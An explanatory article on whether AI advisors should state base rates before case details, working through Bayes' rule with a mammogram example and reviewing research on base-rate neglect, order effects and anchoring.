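# Should AI advisors present base rates before case details?

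## What is a base rate, and what can "presenting it first" mean?

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, without regard to the details of any one case. It matters whenever someone judges a single case on imperfect evidence, as in diagnosis or hiring. People increasingly make such judgments with an AI advisor, which here means any AI system whose output a person uses to make a judgment, from a single-purpose classifier to a chat assistant. The advisor can open with the base rate, the details of the case or its own conclusion, and this choice may affect how much weight the person gives to the base rate.

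Suppose a woman has a routine mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. The result is positive, and she asks a chat assistant whether this means she has cancer.

Many people now ask this kind of question. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 20% use chatbots to help understand lab results and 25% to figure out what is causing symptoms. Of the people who use chatbots for health, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful, though this doesn't measure whether they came away with the right probability. Hospitals are interested too. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* describes a UC San Diego Health trial of a pre-release assistant, built into the MyChart patient portal, that explains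 patients' own test results to them.

### The mammogram example

Suppose that 1% of the women who go for this screening have breast cancer. This 1% is the base rate. The case details are the information specific to the case being judged. Here that is the positive result, but in other cases it might be symptoms or a personal description. The prior probability is the probability of cancer before taking the case details into account. The posterior probability, which is what the woman wants to know, is the probability afterward.

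If the advisor knows nothing else about her, the base rate serves as the prior. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for eye doctors, gives an example. About 2.5% of people over 40 in south India have primary open-angle glaucoma, an eye disease, so a patient of that age who walks into a general eye clinic starts with a 2.5% probability of having it, before any history or examination. (One might object that people who visit eye clinics have more eye disease than their neighbours. Which group to take the base rate from, the reference class, is a real difficulty and gets its own section later.)

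The advisor also needs to know how strongly a positive result points to cancer. Suppose 80% of women with cancer test positive (the test's sensitivity) and 90% of women without cancer test negative (its specificity). The other 10% of women without cancer get a false positive, so a positive result is 80/10 = 8 times as probable for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it. This number is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the case details if the outcome is true divided by their probability if it is false.

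Bayes' rule combines the two. Its simplest form uses odds, which Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, defines as the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Written out for the mammogram, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

$$\frac{P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{positive})}{P(\text{no cancer} \mid \text{positive})} = \frac{P(\text{cancer})}{P(\text{no cancer})} \times \frac{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{cancer})}{P(\text{positive} \mid \text{no cancer})}$$

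A prior of 1% is odds of 1:99. Multiplying by 8 gives 8:99. The probability is the left number divided by the sum of both, which is 8/107, or about 7.5%.

The same calculation can be done with counts of people, which researchers call natural frequencies and many readers find easier. Of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 test positive. So 107 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

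The numbers in this classic problem vary a little between versions. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the figures above and gives the answer as about 7%. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) uses a false-alarm rate of 9.6% and gets 7.8%. It also reports that when Eddy put the problem to physicians, in work from 1982, 95 out of 100 estimated the probability at between 70% and 80%, roughly ten times too high. Giving the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires is called base-rate neglect. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* calls the mammography problem the "drosophila" of this research tradition, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in many of their experiments.

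The probability of cancer after a positive test depends heavily on the base rate. In a group in which 10% have cancer, the same positive result on the same test raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. Habibzadeh gives the example of a general practitioner and a cardiologist, who will read the same cardiac test result differently because heart attacks are much more common among the cardiologist's patients.

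A good answer leaves the woman understanding that she probably does not have cancer, but that her risk is several times higher than it was before the test, so she should go for follow-up. An answer that conveys only one of these points misleads her, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Why the order should not matter

Bayes' rule gives 7.5% whichever fact comes first. Starting from the base rate, the odds of cancer are 1:99, and the positive result multiplies them by 8, giving 8:99. Someone who has not yet heard how common cancer is might instead start from even odds, 1:1. The positive result raises these to 8:1, a probability of 89%. Learning the base rate then multiplies the odds by 1/99, which gives 8:99 again.

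Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, proves the general result. An update multiplies the probability of each possibility by how well it fits the evidence, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so two updates do too. One of Jacobs's examples is a survey of bird species that takes in a count from one year and a count from the next: swapping the years leaves the final estimate unchanged. (In the mammogram case the base rate plays the part of one piece of evidence, applied to a starting point of even odds.)

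The order of facts can change how people interpret them. Jacobs gives the example of "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order Bob seems kind, but in reverse, one starts to wonder whether Bob made Alice ill. The two orders are logically equivalent. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but it shows that if two women read the same facts in different orders and end up with different probabilities, the difference must come from how they read them.

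The one exception is that a reader may assume an advisor leads with whatever matters most, and so infer importance from the order. That inference isn't useful if the same template produces every answer.

Both orders lead to 7.5%, but a reader who sees the base rate first starts at 1%, while one who sees the positive result first starts at 89%. If she adjusts too little, her final estimate will depend on where she started. If the first piece of information has extra influence (a primacy effect), opening with the base rate lowers her estimate and opening with the positive result raises it. If the last piece has extra influence (a recency effect), the reverse is true. For a reader inclined to neglect base rates, a primacy effect is therefore a reason to present the base rate first, and a recency effect is a reason to present it last. Psychology experiments on base rates have often found that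 the last item counts most, but studies of AI advice often find that people's judgments stay close to what they saw first.

### The parts of an advised judgment

Those psychology experiments usually involve two ingredients, the base rate and the case details. A person with an AI advisor has four:

- the base rate: 1% of the women screened have breast cancer;
- the case details: her mammogram was positive, and a positive result carries a likelihood ratio of 8;
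- the AI's conclusion: the probability is about 7.5%, and she should have follow-up tests;
- her own first estimate: whatever she believed before she read the answer.

The conclusion differs in kind from the base rate and the case details because it combines them, if the advisor has done its job. The user's first estimate is easy to overlook because in ordinary use nobody asks for it.

Many experiments on advice use a design called the Judge-Advisor System, in which a person makes a prediction, receives advice and then makes a final decision. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of someone, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation in words, and predicted again. The change between the two predictions shows how much the advice influenced them.

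Without the user's first estimate, a researcher cannot tell whether the AI influenced the user or the user already agreed with it. Von Felten and colleagues, whose participants used an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart, wanted to measure appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. They could measure this only when the user initially disagreed with the AI, because when the first decision already matched the advice, they could not tell whether the user had relied on it. Similarly, if we know only that our patient's final estimate is 7.5%, the advisor may have corrected her guess of 80%, or she may have known the answer already.

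### Three answers to one question

Here are three ways the assistant could answer her. All three use the same three sentences, worded so that they make sense in any order.

Base rate first:

> Of every 1,000 women who have this screening, about 10 have breast cancer. Your mammogram was positive, and a positive result is 8 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. The probability that you have breast cancer is about 7.5%, so you probably do not have it, but you should have follow-up tests.

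Case details first:

> Your mammogram was positive, and a positive result is 8 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. Of every 1,000 women who have this screening, about 10 have breast cancer. The probability that you have breast cancer is about 7.5%, so you probably do not have it, but you should have follow-up tests.

Conclusion first:

> The probability that you have breast cancer is about 7.5%, so you probably do not have it, but you should have follow-up tests. Of every 1,000 women who have this screening, about 10 have breast cancer. Your mammogram was positive, and a positive result is 8 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

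These are some of the six possible orders for three sentences. The conclusion-first answer could also put the case details second, which would change which fact the woman reads last.

Anxious or hurried readers may stop after one sentence. If she does, the conclusion-first answer leaves her with the right number, the base-rate-first answer leaves her with 1%, which is too low, and the case-details-first answer leaves her with "8 times as common" and no base rate to multiply it by. This is a decent argument for putting the conclusion first, but it assumes that the conclusion is right. A woman who reads a wrong number first may have little interest in checking it against the facts that follow.

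The conclusion also makes it harder to predict anything from the older psychology, because the base-rate-first and case-details-first answers both end with "about 7.5%". If she gives the last item the most weight, both answers should leave her close to the right probability, and swapping the first two sentences may make little difference.

### The model's reasoning, the text and the moment of reading

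So far "first" has meant first in the text, but the model may reason in a different order. Many chat assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the interface often hides or collapses it. Such a model can start from the positive result, recall the base rate, calculate 7.5%, and then open its answer with any of the three. A person may understand the answer better in a different order from the one that helped the model calculate it.

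The order in which a model reasons and the order in which it presents its answer are harder to separate when it writes no reasoning beforehand. A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on what is already there. If it opens with its conclusion, it gives a number before writing any of the working, and the sentences that follow may end up defending a wrong one. Researchers comparing answer orders could then mistake a difference in the quality of the conclusions for a difference in how people read them. Jacobs remarks that AI tools meant to behave like humans would need a kind of updating in which order matters. That would be a defect in an advisor whose job is to supply probabilities, because its 7.5% estimate should not depend on where the 1% base rate appeared in its reasoning.

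Any of the three answers could also be shown to the user at different times. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes two workflows. In an AI-first workflow, the person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides whether to accept it. In a human-first workflow, the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. A hospital portal that displays the assistant's explanation beside the test result would be close to AI-first, since the woman would see "positive" and "7.5%" at nearly the same time. A portal that first asked her what she thought the result meant would be human-first.

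*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when people read an AI summary of customer reviews. The 278 participants judged a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read the description, then either the AI summary or the reviews themselves, then the other, and rated the product after each step. The AI summary influenced people more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. This is fairly clean evidence that placement matters, but the ratings were opinions with no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the summary improved people's judgments. The AI summary and the reviews were also separate blocks of text, so the result is only a loose guide to the order of sentences within one answer.

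The woman with the mammogram read the word "positive" before she opened the chat, and she probably formed an estimate right away. She then typed the case details into her question. Even if the advisor puts the base rate at the top of its answer, she reads it after the case details and her own first guess. To present it before both, the advisor would have to give it to her before the result arrived, perhaps when she booked the screening.

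## Why do people give base rates too little weight?

Giving people the base rate first does not guarantee they will use it. In the best-known experiment on base-rate neglect, participants read the base rate before the case details and still gave it too little weight.

### The engineer-lawyer experiment

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told participants that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each. One group (85 people) learned that 30 of the professionals were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and another (86 people) learned the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful 45-year-old with no interest in politics who spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical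 puzzles.

The design works even though nobody knows how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering. By Bayes' rule, each group should multiply its prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the description. The likelihood ratio is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides one group's odds by the other's:

$$\frac{70/30}{30/70} \approx 5.44$$

The group told of 70 engineers should give odds 5.44 times as high as the group told of 30, whatever the description. If the group told of 30 puts the chance that the person described is an engineer at 50%, the group told of 70 should put it at about 84%. Their average answers were 50% and 55%, respectively.

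One description, of a man named Dick, contained nothing about his job. He was 30, married, able and well liked. The right answer was the base rate, 30% or 70% depending on the group, but the median answer in both groups was 50%. When participants had no description, they correctly answered 30% and 70%. So they understood the base rate but stopped using it once they had a description, even an uninformative one.

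### Competing explanations

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, which they call representativeness. Jack sounds just as much like an engineer when there are fewer engineers in the pool. To test this idea, they described a graduate student, Tom W., as orderly, unsociable and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A separate group of 114 psychology graduate students ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. The two sets of average ranks correlated at 0.97. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although other participants had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students as computer science. Yet the psychology students expected predictions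 based on the kind of personality test behind the sketch to be right only 23% of the time.

Resemblance can't be the whole explanation, because people also neglect base rates when there is nothing to resemble. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, used a problem about a hit-and-run accident at night. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and a court finds that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the odds that the cab was Green are 15:85 times 4, or 12:17, a probability of 41%. The cab was probably Blue. The median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy, and only about 10% of participants came close to 41%. (Bar-Hillel reports that reversing the order of the two facts made no difference here, though other experiments have found order effects.)

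Bar-Hillel argues that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant. They rank information by apparent relevance, placing a fact about this particular cab, or one that seems to cause the outcome, above a general statistic. The psychologist Ajzen had made a similar proposal about causes. To test her explanation, Bar-Hillel kept the numbers and changed the story. A pumping station has two motors, and motor A has caused 85% of past breakdowns and motor B 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right 80% of the time points to B. Here the base rate seems to describe the motors themselves, since it suggests that A is in worse shape. The median answer from 39 people was 40%, almost exactly right. She also made the case evidence seem as incidental as the base rate, by having a victim hear an intercom in the cab when 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs have one. The median answer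 was 48%.

This is good evidence that perceived relevance matters, but the effect varied. Bar-Hillel ran seven versions of these two problems with different cover stories, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. The most common answer overall was still 80%.

Nisbett, Borgida and colleagues proposed in 1975 that people give base rates too little weight because base rates are pale and abstract, while a description of a person is vivid. Bar-Hillel objects that people also neglect the base rate in the cab problem, which contains no vivid person, only a percentage for the cabs and another for the witness. In *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, Obrecht and Chesney (2016) had participants rate an argument based on a stereotyped description, which drew their attention back to it. If vividness were the problem, this should have made them rely on the description more, but they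 relied on it less.

Another possibility is that people notice the base rate but side with the description when the two conflict. Obrecht and Chesney cite earlier findings that people answer more slowly, and with less confidence, when the description and the base rate point to different groups. People who had simply missed the base rate would have no reason to hesitate. Psychologists have also asked for two answers to each problem, the first thing that comes to mind and then a considered one. With groups as lopsided as 995 nurses and 5 doctors, the base rate affected even the quick answers. When it conflicted with the description, answers fell into two clumps, one near the base rate and one near the stereotype, and most people gave answers of both kinds at some point. Thinking longer moved people toward the base rate about as often as away from it. (A ratio of 995 to 5 is hard to miss, so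 a base rate of 30% might not register as quickly.)

*How People Use Statistics* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people attend to whichever feature of a problem stands out and answer with the number attached to it. A feature can stand out because it strongly favours one possibility, or because the wording displays it prominently. This account also explains why people sometimes give base rates too much weight.

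In one experiment, people answered the same problem in two forms. In the first, a computer picks urn A with probability 25% or urn B with probability 75%, then draws a ball from it. Urn A is 80% green and urn B is 20% green. The ball is green, and people estimate the probability that it came from urn A. In the second, 25% of cabs are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says a cab was green. People estimate the probability that it was. The correct answer to both is 57%. With urns, many people answered 25%, which is the base rate alone, and others answered about 50% or 80%. With cabs, many more answered 80%, which ignores the base rate. A fixed tendency to underweight base rates cannot explain this difference, because the two problems are mathematically the same.

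With a base rate of 15%, the researchers then strengthened the evidence by raising the share of matching balls in each urn from 70% to 90%. The share of people who answered with the base rate alone fell from 33% to 23%, and the share who answered with the strength of the evidence alone rose from 16% to 23%. The share near the correct answer barely changed. Stronger evidence seems to have led some people to ignore the base rate altogether. Participants' reports of what they had attended to matched their answers, although some may have reported what fitted the answer they had already given.

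Of these accounts, the one based on attention covers the most results, including the motor problem if a causal story makes a base rate stand out. But the model behind these experiments does not explain what makes wording prominent. The researchers measure prominence instead, so this version of the model can't predict which of two untested sentences will work better. (In separate work, Bordalo and colleagues extend it with a theory of prominence, based on the categories people have experienced and on cues that stand out visually.) For an AI advisor, the wording of a base rate may matter as much as its position. People treated "15% of cabs are Green" and "motor B caused 15% of the breakdowns" very differently, even though the percentage is the same.

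### How general is neglect?

*The base rate fallacy reconsidered* (Koehler, 1996) argues that psychologists overstated how much people neglect base rates. In Koehler's reading of the literature, people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they learn them through experience or when the base rates are more informative than the case details. He also disputes the use of Bayes' rule to judge people's answers to word problems, because the rule gives the right answer only if its assumptions hold, and researchers often did not check them.

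*Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) gives the example of guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party. The share of each profession among all men in the country is a poor place to start, because the dean did not invite guests at random. The engineer-lawyer problem has the same weakness. Participants had only the experimenter's word that the descriptions were drawn at random from a set of 100, and Kahneman and Tversky had in fact written some of them to fit a stereotype. A suspicious participant would have had good reason to discount the base rate.

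So Gigerenzer and colleagues let some students see the sampling. These students watched the experimenter put ten folded sheets marked E or L into an urn, then drew one themselves, while others read the original instructions. The draw was staged too, since every sheet in an urn carried the same description. Average answers under the two base rates differed by 9.8 points with the original instructions, about twice the difference in 1973, and by 17.3 points when students drew the sheets. On an index where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means following Bayes' rule, use of the base rate rose from 0.35 to 0.63.

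*Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a reply to Koehler, accepts much of his critique but argues that he may have overstated it, and that laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard are worth keeping. Another reply, *Are base rates a natural category of information?* (1996), argues that the fallacy may not even be definable outside the laboratory, where information rarely comes sorted into base rates and case details. That objection has less force for AI advisors, because an advisor that states a base rate and then describes the case sorts the information for the reader, much as an experimenter would. But Koehler's worry about whether the base rate is the right prior still applies in full. In *Why do frequency formats improve Bayesian reasoning?*, Gigerenzer describes driving to an HIV test and wondering which of the groups he belonged to should supply his base rate.

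In *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* (2023), Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti point out that the engineer-lawyer problem has no single Bayesian answer, because participants aren't told how common Jack's traits are among engineers and lawyers. They asked each participant to estimate this first, then compared the final answer with what those estimates implied. Their objection means that no one answer to the Jack question can be called wrong, but it doesn't affect the 1973 comparison between the two groups, where the likelihood ratio cancelled. They summarise the research as showing that people rarely ignore base rates entirely but usually give them too little weight.

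### Measuring the prior weight

"Too little weight" needs a number if anyone is to compare one way of presenting a base rate with another. Grether proposed the standard method in 1980, and Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, note that many papers now use it. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns its multiplication into addition, so a researcher can fit a straight-line equation to people's answers:

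$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = a + b \ln(\text{prior odds}) + c \ln(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

The posterior odds are those implied by the person's answer. The coefficient b is the weight on the prior, and c is the weight on the evidence. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 0 and b = c = 1, and someone who ignores the base rate has b = 0.

Take the mammogram, with its likelihood ratio of 8, and suppose a reader answers for two groups of women. Log odds are in brackets.

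| Base rate | Correct answer | Reader's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (−4.60) | 7.5% (−2.52) | 45% (−0.20) |
| 10% (−2.20) | 47% (−0.12) | 73% (0.99) |

Between the rows, the log prior odds rise by 2.40. The log odds of the correct answers rise by the same amount, which is a prior weight of 1. The log odds of the reader's answers rise by 1.19, a prior weight of 1.19/2.40, or about 0.5. A reader who said 89% both times would have a prior weight of 0.

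A researcher can't estimate the prior weight from one answer. A reader who says 45% in the first row might be giving the base rate half its proper weight, or giving it full weight and the test result about 2.1 times its proper weight. To tell which, the researcher has to vary both the base rate and the strength of the evidence.

The same arithmetic, applied to the group averages in the engineer-lawyer studies, gives a prior weight of roughly 0.12 for the 1973 study, 0.23 for the replication by Gigerenzer and colleagues, and 0.41 when participants drew the sheets themselves. These rough figures are probably too low, because averaging percentages across different descriptions shrinks the differences.

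An average can also mislead more seriously by hiding differences between participants. Suppose half the participants answer with the base rate alone (b = 1, c = 0) and half with the evidence alone (b = 0, c = 1). Both regression weights would be 0.5, as though everyone had combined the two facts cautiously, when nobody combined them. This is a realistic case because Bordalo and colleagues found that hardly anyone's answer was near the average. A study of answer order should therefore report the distribution of answers as well as the prior weight.

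Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, argues that people can also get a second base rate wrong, that of the cue, meaning the sign or test result they predict from. In the mammogram example, 107 of every 1,000 women test positive. Learners tend to judge a cue they see often to be a stronger predictor than an equally good but rarer one, and Shavit treats this as a failure to divide by how common the cue is. The distinction between the two base rates is mathematically sound. It doesn't matter when people choose between two outcomes given the same cue, because both probabilities are divided by the same cue frequency, but it can affect ratings. Raising the base rate of cancer from 1% to 10% also raises the share of positive tests from 10.7% to 17%, so a change in ratings might reflect either base rate. Whether people weight the two separately is untested. The distinction probably matters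 little for an advisor that states the likelihood ratio outright, because the user doesn't have to learn from experience how well the cue predicts.

### What reduces neglect

Obrecht and Chesney tested whether prompting people to think would lead them to give base rates more weight. Their 438 students read about people such as Paul, who lives in a posh suburb and sounds like a doctor, but who comes from a group of 997 nurses and 3 doctors. Before judging, some students rated the strength of an argument that Paul was probably a nurse because nearly everyone in the group was. This raised the average answer from 2.57 to 2.91 on a scale from 1 (very confident in the stereotype) to 6 (very confident in the base rate). Rating an argument for the stereotype also moved answers toward the base rate, from 2.61 to 2.86, which suggests that the thinking itself caused the shift.

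The gain is real but small, and the average stayed on the stereotype's side of the midpoint. Students with weaker number skills gained the most from rating the base-rate argument alone, going from 2.15 to 2.85, while those with stronger skills gained nothing. Students rated the argument as stronger when it explained why the base rate mattered, but their judgments of Paul were no different. An AI advisor that adds a sentence on why base rates matter may therefore get users to agree without changing their estimates. Asking users to weigh the base rate might have more effect.

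*Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) tested whether experience corrects the error, using the numbers from the cab problem. Of 100 projects, 15 are successes, and a test classifies a project correctly 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, the computer drew a project and its test result, and participants then saw whether the project had succeeded. They could also see a record of all earlier rounds.

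In the first round, 56% of participants ignored the base rate completely, and the average estimate after a positive test was 64%. After 200 rounds it was 54%, still well above the correct 41%. A separate group that saw only the outcomes, and wasn't told the base rate or the test's accuracy, ended closer to the correct answer, at 46%.

Further experiments help to explain this. In one, the only change was that the researchers told participants after the first round if their answer was wrong. Their average fell to 43% by the end, so they could learn from the outcomes once they doubted themselves. In another, participants could lock in their answers and stop looking at outcomes. Only half of those who had the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds, against 94% of those without them, because the numbers had made them confident in a wrong answer. When the researchers instead summarised the outcomes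 in a running table, so that nobody had to keep count, the group with the numbers reached 44%.

A user who has the base rate and the test's accuracy but not the conclusion is in the same position as these participants in round one, which matters for the order of an advisor's answer. A radiologist may later learn how hundreds of such cases turned out, but the woman with the mammogram has one result and no record to check her guess against. The advisor's answer therefore has to correct any mistake in her guess.

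## Do people use a base rate more when it comes first or last?

The woman with the mammogram needs an answer that corrects her guess, and one of the easiest things for a designer to change is which fact she reads first. Forecasters' rule is to start with the base rate, but several laboratory experiments have found that people give more weight to whatever they read last. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people revise their estimate as they read or form a single estimate at the end.

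### The case for starting with the base rate

In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, a business-strategy researcher, described two ways to make a forecast. Someone taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan, the people involved and foreseeable obstacles. Someone taking the outside view looks for a base rate by asking how similar cases turned out.

Their example came from a team in Israel that Kahneman had joined to write a high-school curriculum on decision-making. The members, including an expert on curricula, estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the expert how comparable teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

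In this story the base rate came last, after everyone had committed to a number, and nobody changed their plans. This is only an anecdote, and the team may have had other reasons to continue, but it illustrates the worry that people who start from the details will not adjust their estimates much when they later see the statistics.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, argues for starting with the base rate in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner. They describe a family, the Renzettis, including their jobs, small house, young son and live-in grandmother, and ask how likely the family is to have a pet. Most people start with these details, but a good forecaster first finds out that 62% of American households own a pet, then adjusts up or down based on what they know about the family. Tetlock's reason is anchoring, in which a value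 people see earlier pulls their final judgment toward it. Since people tend to adjust too little from wherever they start, they should start somewhere sensible.

In the mammogram case, a reader who starts at 1% and adjusts too little might stop at 3%. A reader who starts at 89%, where the positive result alone would put her, might stop at 50%. Both miss the correct 7.5%, but 3% is much closer. (It is not obviously the safer mistake, since a woman who believes her risk is 3% may skip the follow-up.)

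Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training improved the accuracy scores of volunteers in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments by 6% to 11%. Looking for comparable cases was only one of several techniques taught, so the improvement can't be credited to the order in which people considered the facts. The forecasters also chose their own base rates, and someone who has searched for a number may stick to it more firmly than someone who reads it in the first line of a chatbot's answer.

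Putting the base rate first may not be enough to make people use it. Participants in the engineer-lawyer experiment read the base rate first, but after reading Dick's uninformative description, they judged the probability that he was an engineer to be 50%. If they had anchored on the base rate, their estimates should have stayed near it.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 remedy uses the base rate at the start and again at the end, with an explicit correction. The forecaster picks a group of similar cases, finds out how their outcomes are distributed and makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. The forecaster then judges how well such intuitions predict the outcome and moves the estimate toward the group average. The less well they predict it, the further the estimate moves.

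### Experiments that moved the base rate

Krosnick, Li and Lehman published the main evidence against the forecasters' rule in 1990. Experimenters had usually given the base rate first and the description second. If people favour whatever they read last, this order alone would produce some of the neglect of base rates. Across their seven studies, people gave more weight to whichever item came last, so they used the base rate more when it followed the description. Obrecht and Chesney cite this as support for the idea that stereotypes outweigh base rates partly because they are more salient.

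Later researchers have accounted for the effect when designing their experiments. *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, a study of how people use statistics when they reason about such problems, notes that its second experiment gave the sizes of the groups last, as did the earlier rapid-answer experiments it was modelled on. Putting them last may have made people more likely to use them. For the next two experiments, the researchers varied the order of the statistical facts just before the question.

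Bar-Hillel reported that order made no difference in the cab problem, and an earlier study of that problem suggests why. Lyon and Slovic asked participants to choose among three written arguments: that only the base rate mattered, that only the witness mattered, or that both did. Half chose the witness-only argument, although the correct argument, that both mattered, was among the options. Readers who think the base rate is irrelevant have no reason to use it, whether it comes first or last.

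Erb and Kloos, in *Signs of Non-Linearity in Base-Rate Neglect*, found an effect in the opposite direction from Krosnick's. In their study, 24 undergraduates each solved 18 problems while thinking aloud. In one problem, a study includes 5 sixteen-year-olds and 995 fifty-year-olds. Ellen, a participant drawn at random, likes hip hop, wears tight jeans and has a small nose piercing. Half of the students chose the more likely age from two options, and half wrote a probability. Within each half, some read the group sizes first and others read them last.

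When students chose between two options, order made no difference. When the description and the base rate conflicted, they picked the larger group only 19% of the time. Order made a large difference when students wrote probabilities. Students who read the base rate first put the probability on the correct side of 50% about 98% of the time across all the problems. Those who read it last did so on only 31% of the conflicting problems.

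This result is weaker support for putting the base rate first than it looks. Each combination of order and answer format had only six students, and the students who read the base rate first may have overcorrected. Erb and Kloos also scored the answers more strictly, counting a probability for the smaller group as correct only if it was no higher than the base rate. By this standard, 81% of answers were correct with the base rate first and 6% with it last. But Ellen's nose piercing is evidence that she is sixteen. If her description is 50 times as common among sixteen-year-olds as among fifty-year-olds, the odds that she is sixteen are 5 × 50 to 995, a probability of about 20%. Under the strict scoring, 20% is wrong and 0.5% is right. So the students with the high scores were mostly giving the base rate and ignoring Ellen's description, which is also a mistake.

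The study does help to rule out the explanation that students neglected the base rate simply because they forgot it. On a surprise memory test afterward, all the groups remembered better than chance which population was larger.

The most direct recent test is *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating* (Agranov and Reshidi, 2026), which uses the fact that a base rate is mathematically the same as one more piece of evidence. For example, learning that 85% of projects fail is equivalent to starting with a 50% chance of failure and then seeing a negative result from a test that is right 85% of the time. This lets the researchers present the same problem as a base rate followed by a test result, as two test results in either order, or as two test results at once.

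Agranov and Reshidi found a sizable recency effect on both easy and hard problems. Participants made smaller mistakes when they saw the base rate and the test result together than when they saw the base rate and then the test result. On the easier problem, whose numbers have been used to illustrate base-rate neglect for decades, seeing both together eliminated the neglect. They conclude that neglect comes mainly from the difficulty of the problem and from receiving the information in sequence.

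Agranov and Reshidi define a problem's difficulty as how sharply the correct answer responds to small changes in the numbers. Suppose a test that is 85% accurate indicates failure and one that is 80% accurate indicates success. The probability of success is then 41%. If the accuracies are 97% and 92%, the gap is still five points, but the probability drops to 26%. People don't adjust enough for this, so they underweight the stronger evidence. On hard problems, Agranov and Reshidi therefore recommend presenting the stronger evidence last, so that the recency effect offsets the underweighting.

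The mammogram problem looks like a hard one by this definition. A base rate of 1% is equivalent to a negative result from a test that is 99% accurate, and the positive mammogram, with its likelihood ratio of 8, is equivalent to a positive result from a test that is 89% accurate. The base rate is stronger, so the recommendation would be to put it last. That advice extrapolates from abstract problems about projects to a frightened patient, and it relies on one bias offsetting another. If a reader has only one of the biases, this order could make her answer worse.

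### Why the last item might count more

Krosnick and colleagues traced the effect to a conversational convention, which is that people assume a speaker saves the important thing for last. For example, "Only 1 in 100 women screened has breast cancer, but your mammogram was positive" gives the same facts as "Your mammogram was positive, but only 1 in 100 women screened has breast cancer." Most listeners would hear the first as a warning and the second as reassurance, because they take the speaker's point to be whatever comes after "but". On this account, readers give the last item more weight because they infer that the speaker thinks it matters more, not because they get the arithmetic wrong.

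The idea builds on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that conversation depends on cooperation. Listeners assume that speakers are trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987) applied this to the engineer-lawyer experiment. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the descriptions came from psychologists who had interviewed and tested the people described, and promised a bonus for answers close to those of an expert panel. A reasonable participant might conclude that the experimenter wanted a judgment of personality.

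To test this, Schwarz and colleagues gave 44 German students a description of Hans K., much like Jack, and a base rate of 30% engineers. Some students read that a psychologist or researcher had written the description. Others read that a computer had drawn its sentences at random from a file on Hans. The researchers also varied whether the task sounded like psychology or like statistics, by changing who had supposedly collected the information and who was good at the task. These were the average estimates that Hans was an engineer:

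| Task presented as | Description written by a person | Sentences drawn by a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics | 55% | 74% |

In the psychology version, students relied on the description far less when a computer had assembled it, and their average estimate came fairly close to the base rate. Schwarz and colleagues argue that people can't assume randomly selected sentences are relevant, as they can when a person chose what to say. In the statistics version, students relied on the description more when a computer had assembled it. The researchers' explanation is that students thinking about statistics regard random sampling as a good way to get a representative picture. They had raised this possibility before the experiment but made no firm prediction for the statistics version. That result is also less solid than the psychology one, because with 11 students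 per condition the difference between 55% and 74% could easily be chance.

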